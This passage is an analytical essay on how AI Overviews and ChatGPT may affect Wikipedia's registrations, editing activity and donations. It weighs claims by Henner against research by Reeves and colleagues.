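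If AI Overviews reduce Wikipedia's traffic by 100 million visits a month, at one to three pages each, and one view in 73,000 leads to a registration, Wikipedia would lose between 1,400 and 4,100 new accounts a month, or 0.7% to 2% of the total. The true loss is probably smaller, because people satisfied with a two-line summary were unlikely to register. Small losses could still add up over several years, particularly if views keep falling.

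Editing has held up better than registration. Henner reports that edits rose 37% between 2016 and 2025. He also says that edits per new user have doubled, and takes this as a sign that fewer volunteers are doing more work. But that ratio is the change in edits (1.37) divided by the change in registrations (0.64). New accounts make few of the edits, so the ratio doesn't measure how much work each volunteer does.

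Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) provide firmer evidence that a small group of editors does much of the work. On English Wikipedia, the number of people editing articles each month has fallen by about 69% from its peak, and the number of article edits has fallen by about 55% from its peak around 2007. The most active 1% of editors now make a larger share of article edits. Nearly all of this happened before ChatGPT was released. After the release, the number of newcomers on article discussion pages rose 43.5% relative to the number who edited articles, though part of that rise could come from fewer newcomers editing articles.

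Reeves and colleagues cite work by Wagner and Jiang that found a significant relationship between the number of readers and the number of contributors. But an event such as the election of a pope brings both readers and editors to an article, so the two can rise together without one causing the other. The comparison of articles that ChatGPT could and couldn't have written is closer to a test of whether losing readers reduces editing. Articles similar to its output lost many views relative to the others but hardly any edits, so readership can evidently fall for a year or so without editing falling much. The study ended in 2023, so it could not measure any loss of people who would have become editors three years later.

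There is even less evidence about donations. Henner argues that fewer visitors mean fewer people see the banners, which reduces donations, but he cites no fall in revenue. His claim that all of Wikimedia's sustainability rests on visits is also overstated, since Wikimedia Enterprise already brings in some income from companies, including Google. The lost visits came mostly from search, so donations may fall more slowly than visits if regular readers give more than people who arrive once from Google. The Foundation seems to rely on this in its plan, which aims to increase sign-ups for recurring donations by at least 8% and to persuade donors to create accounts.
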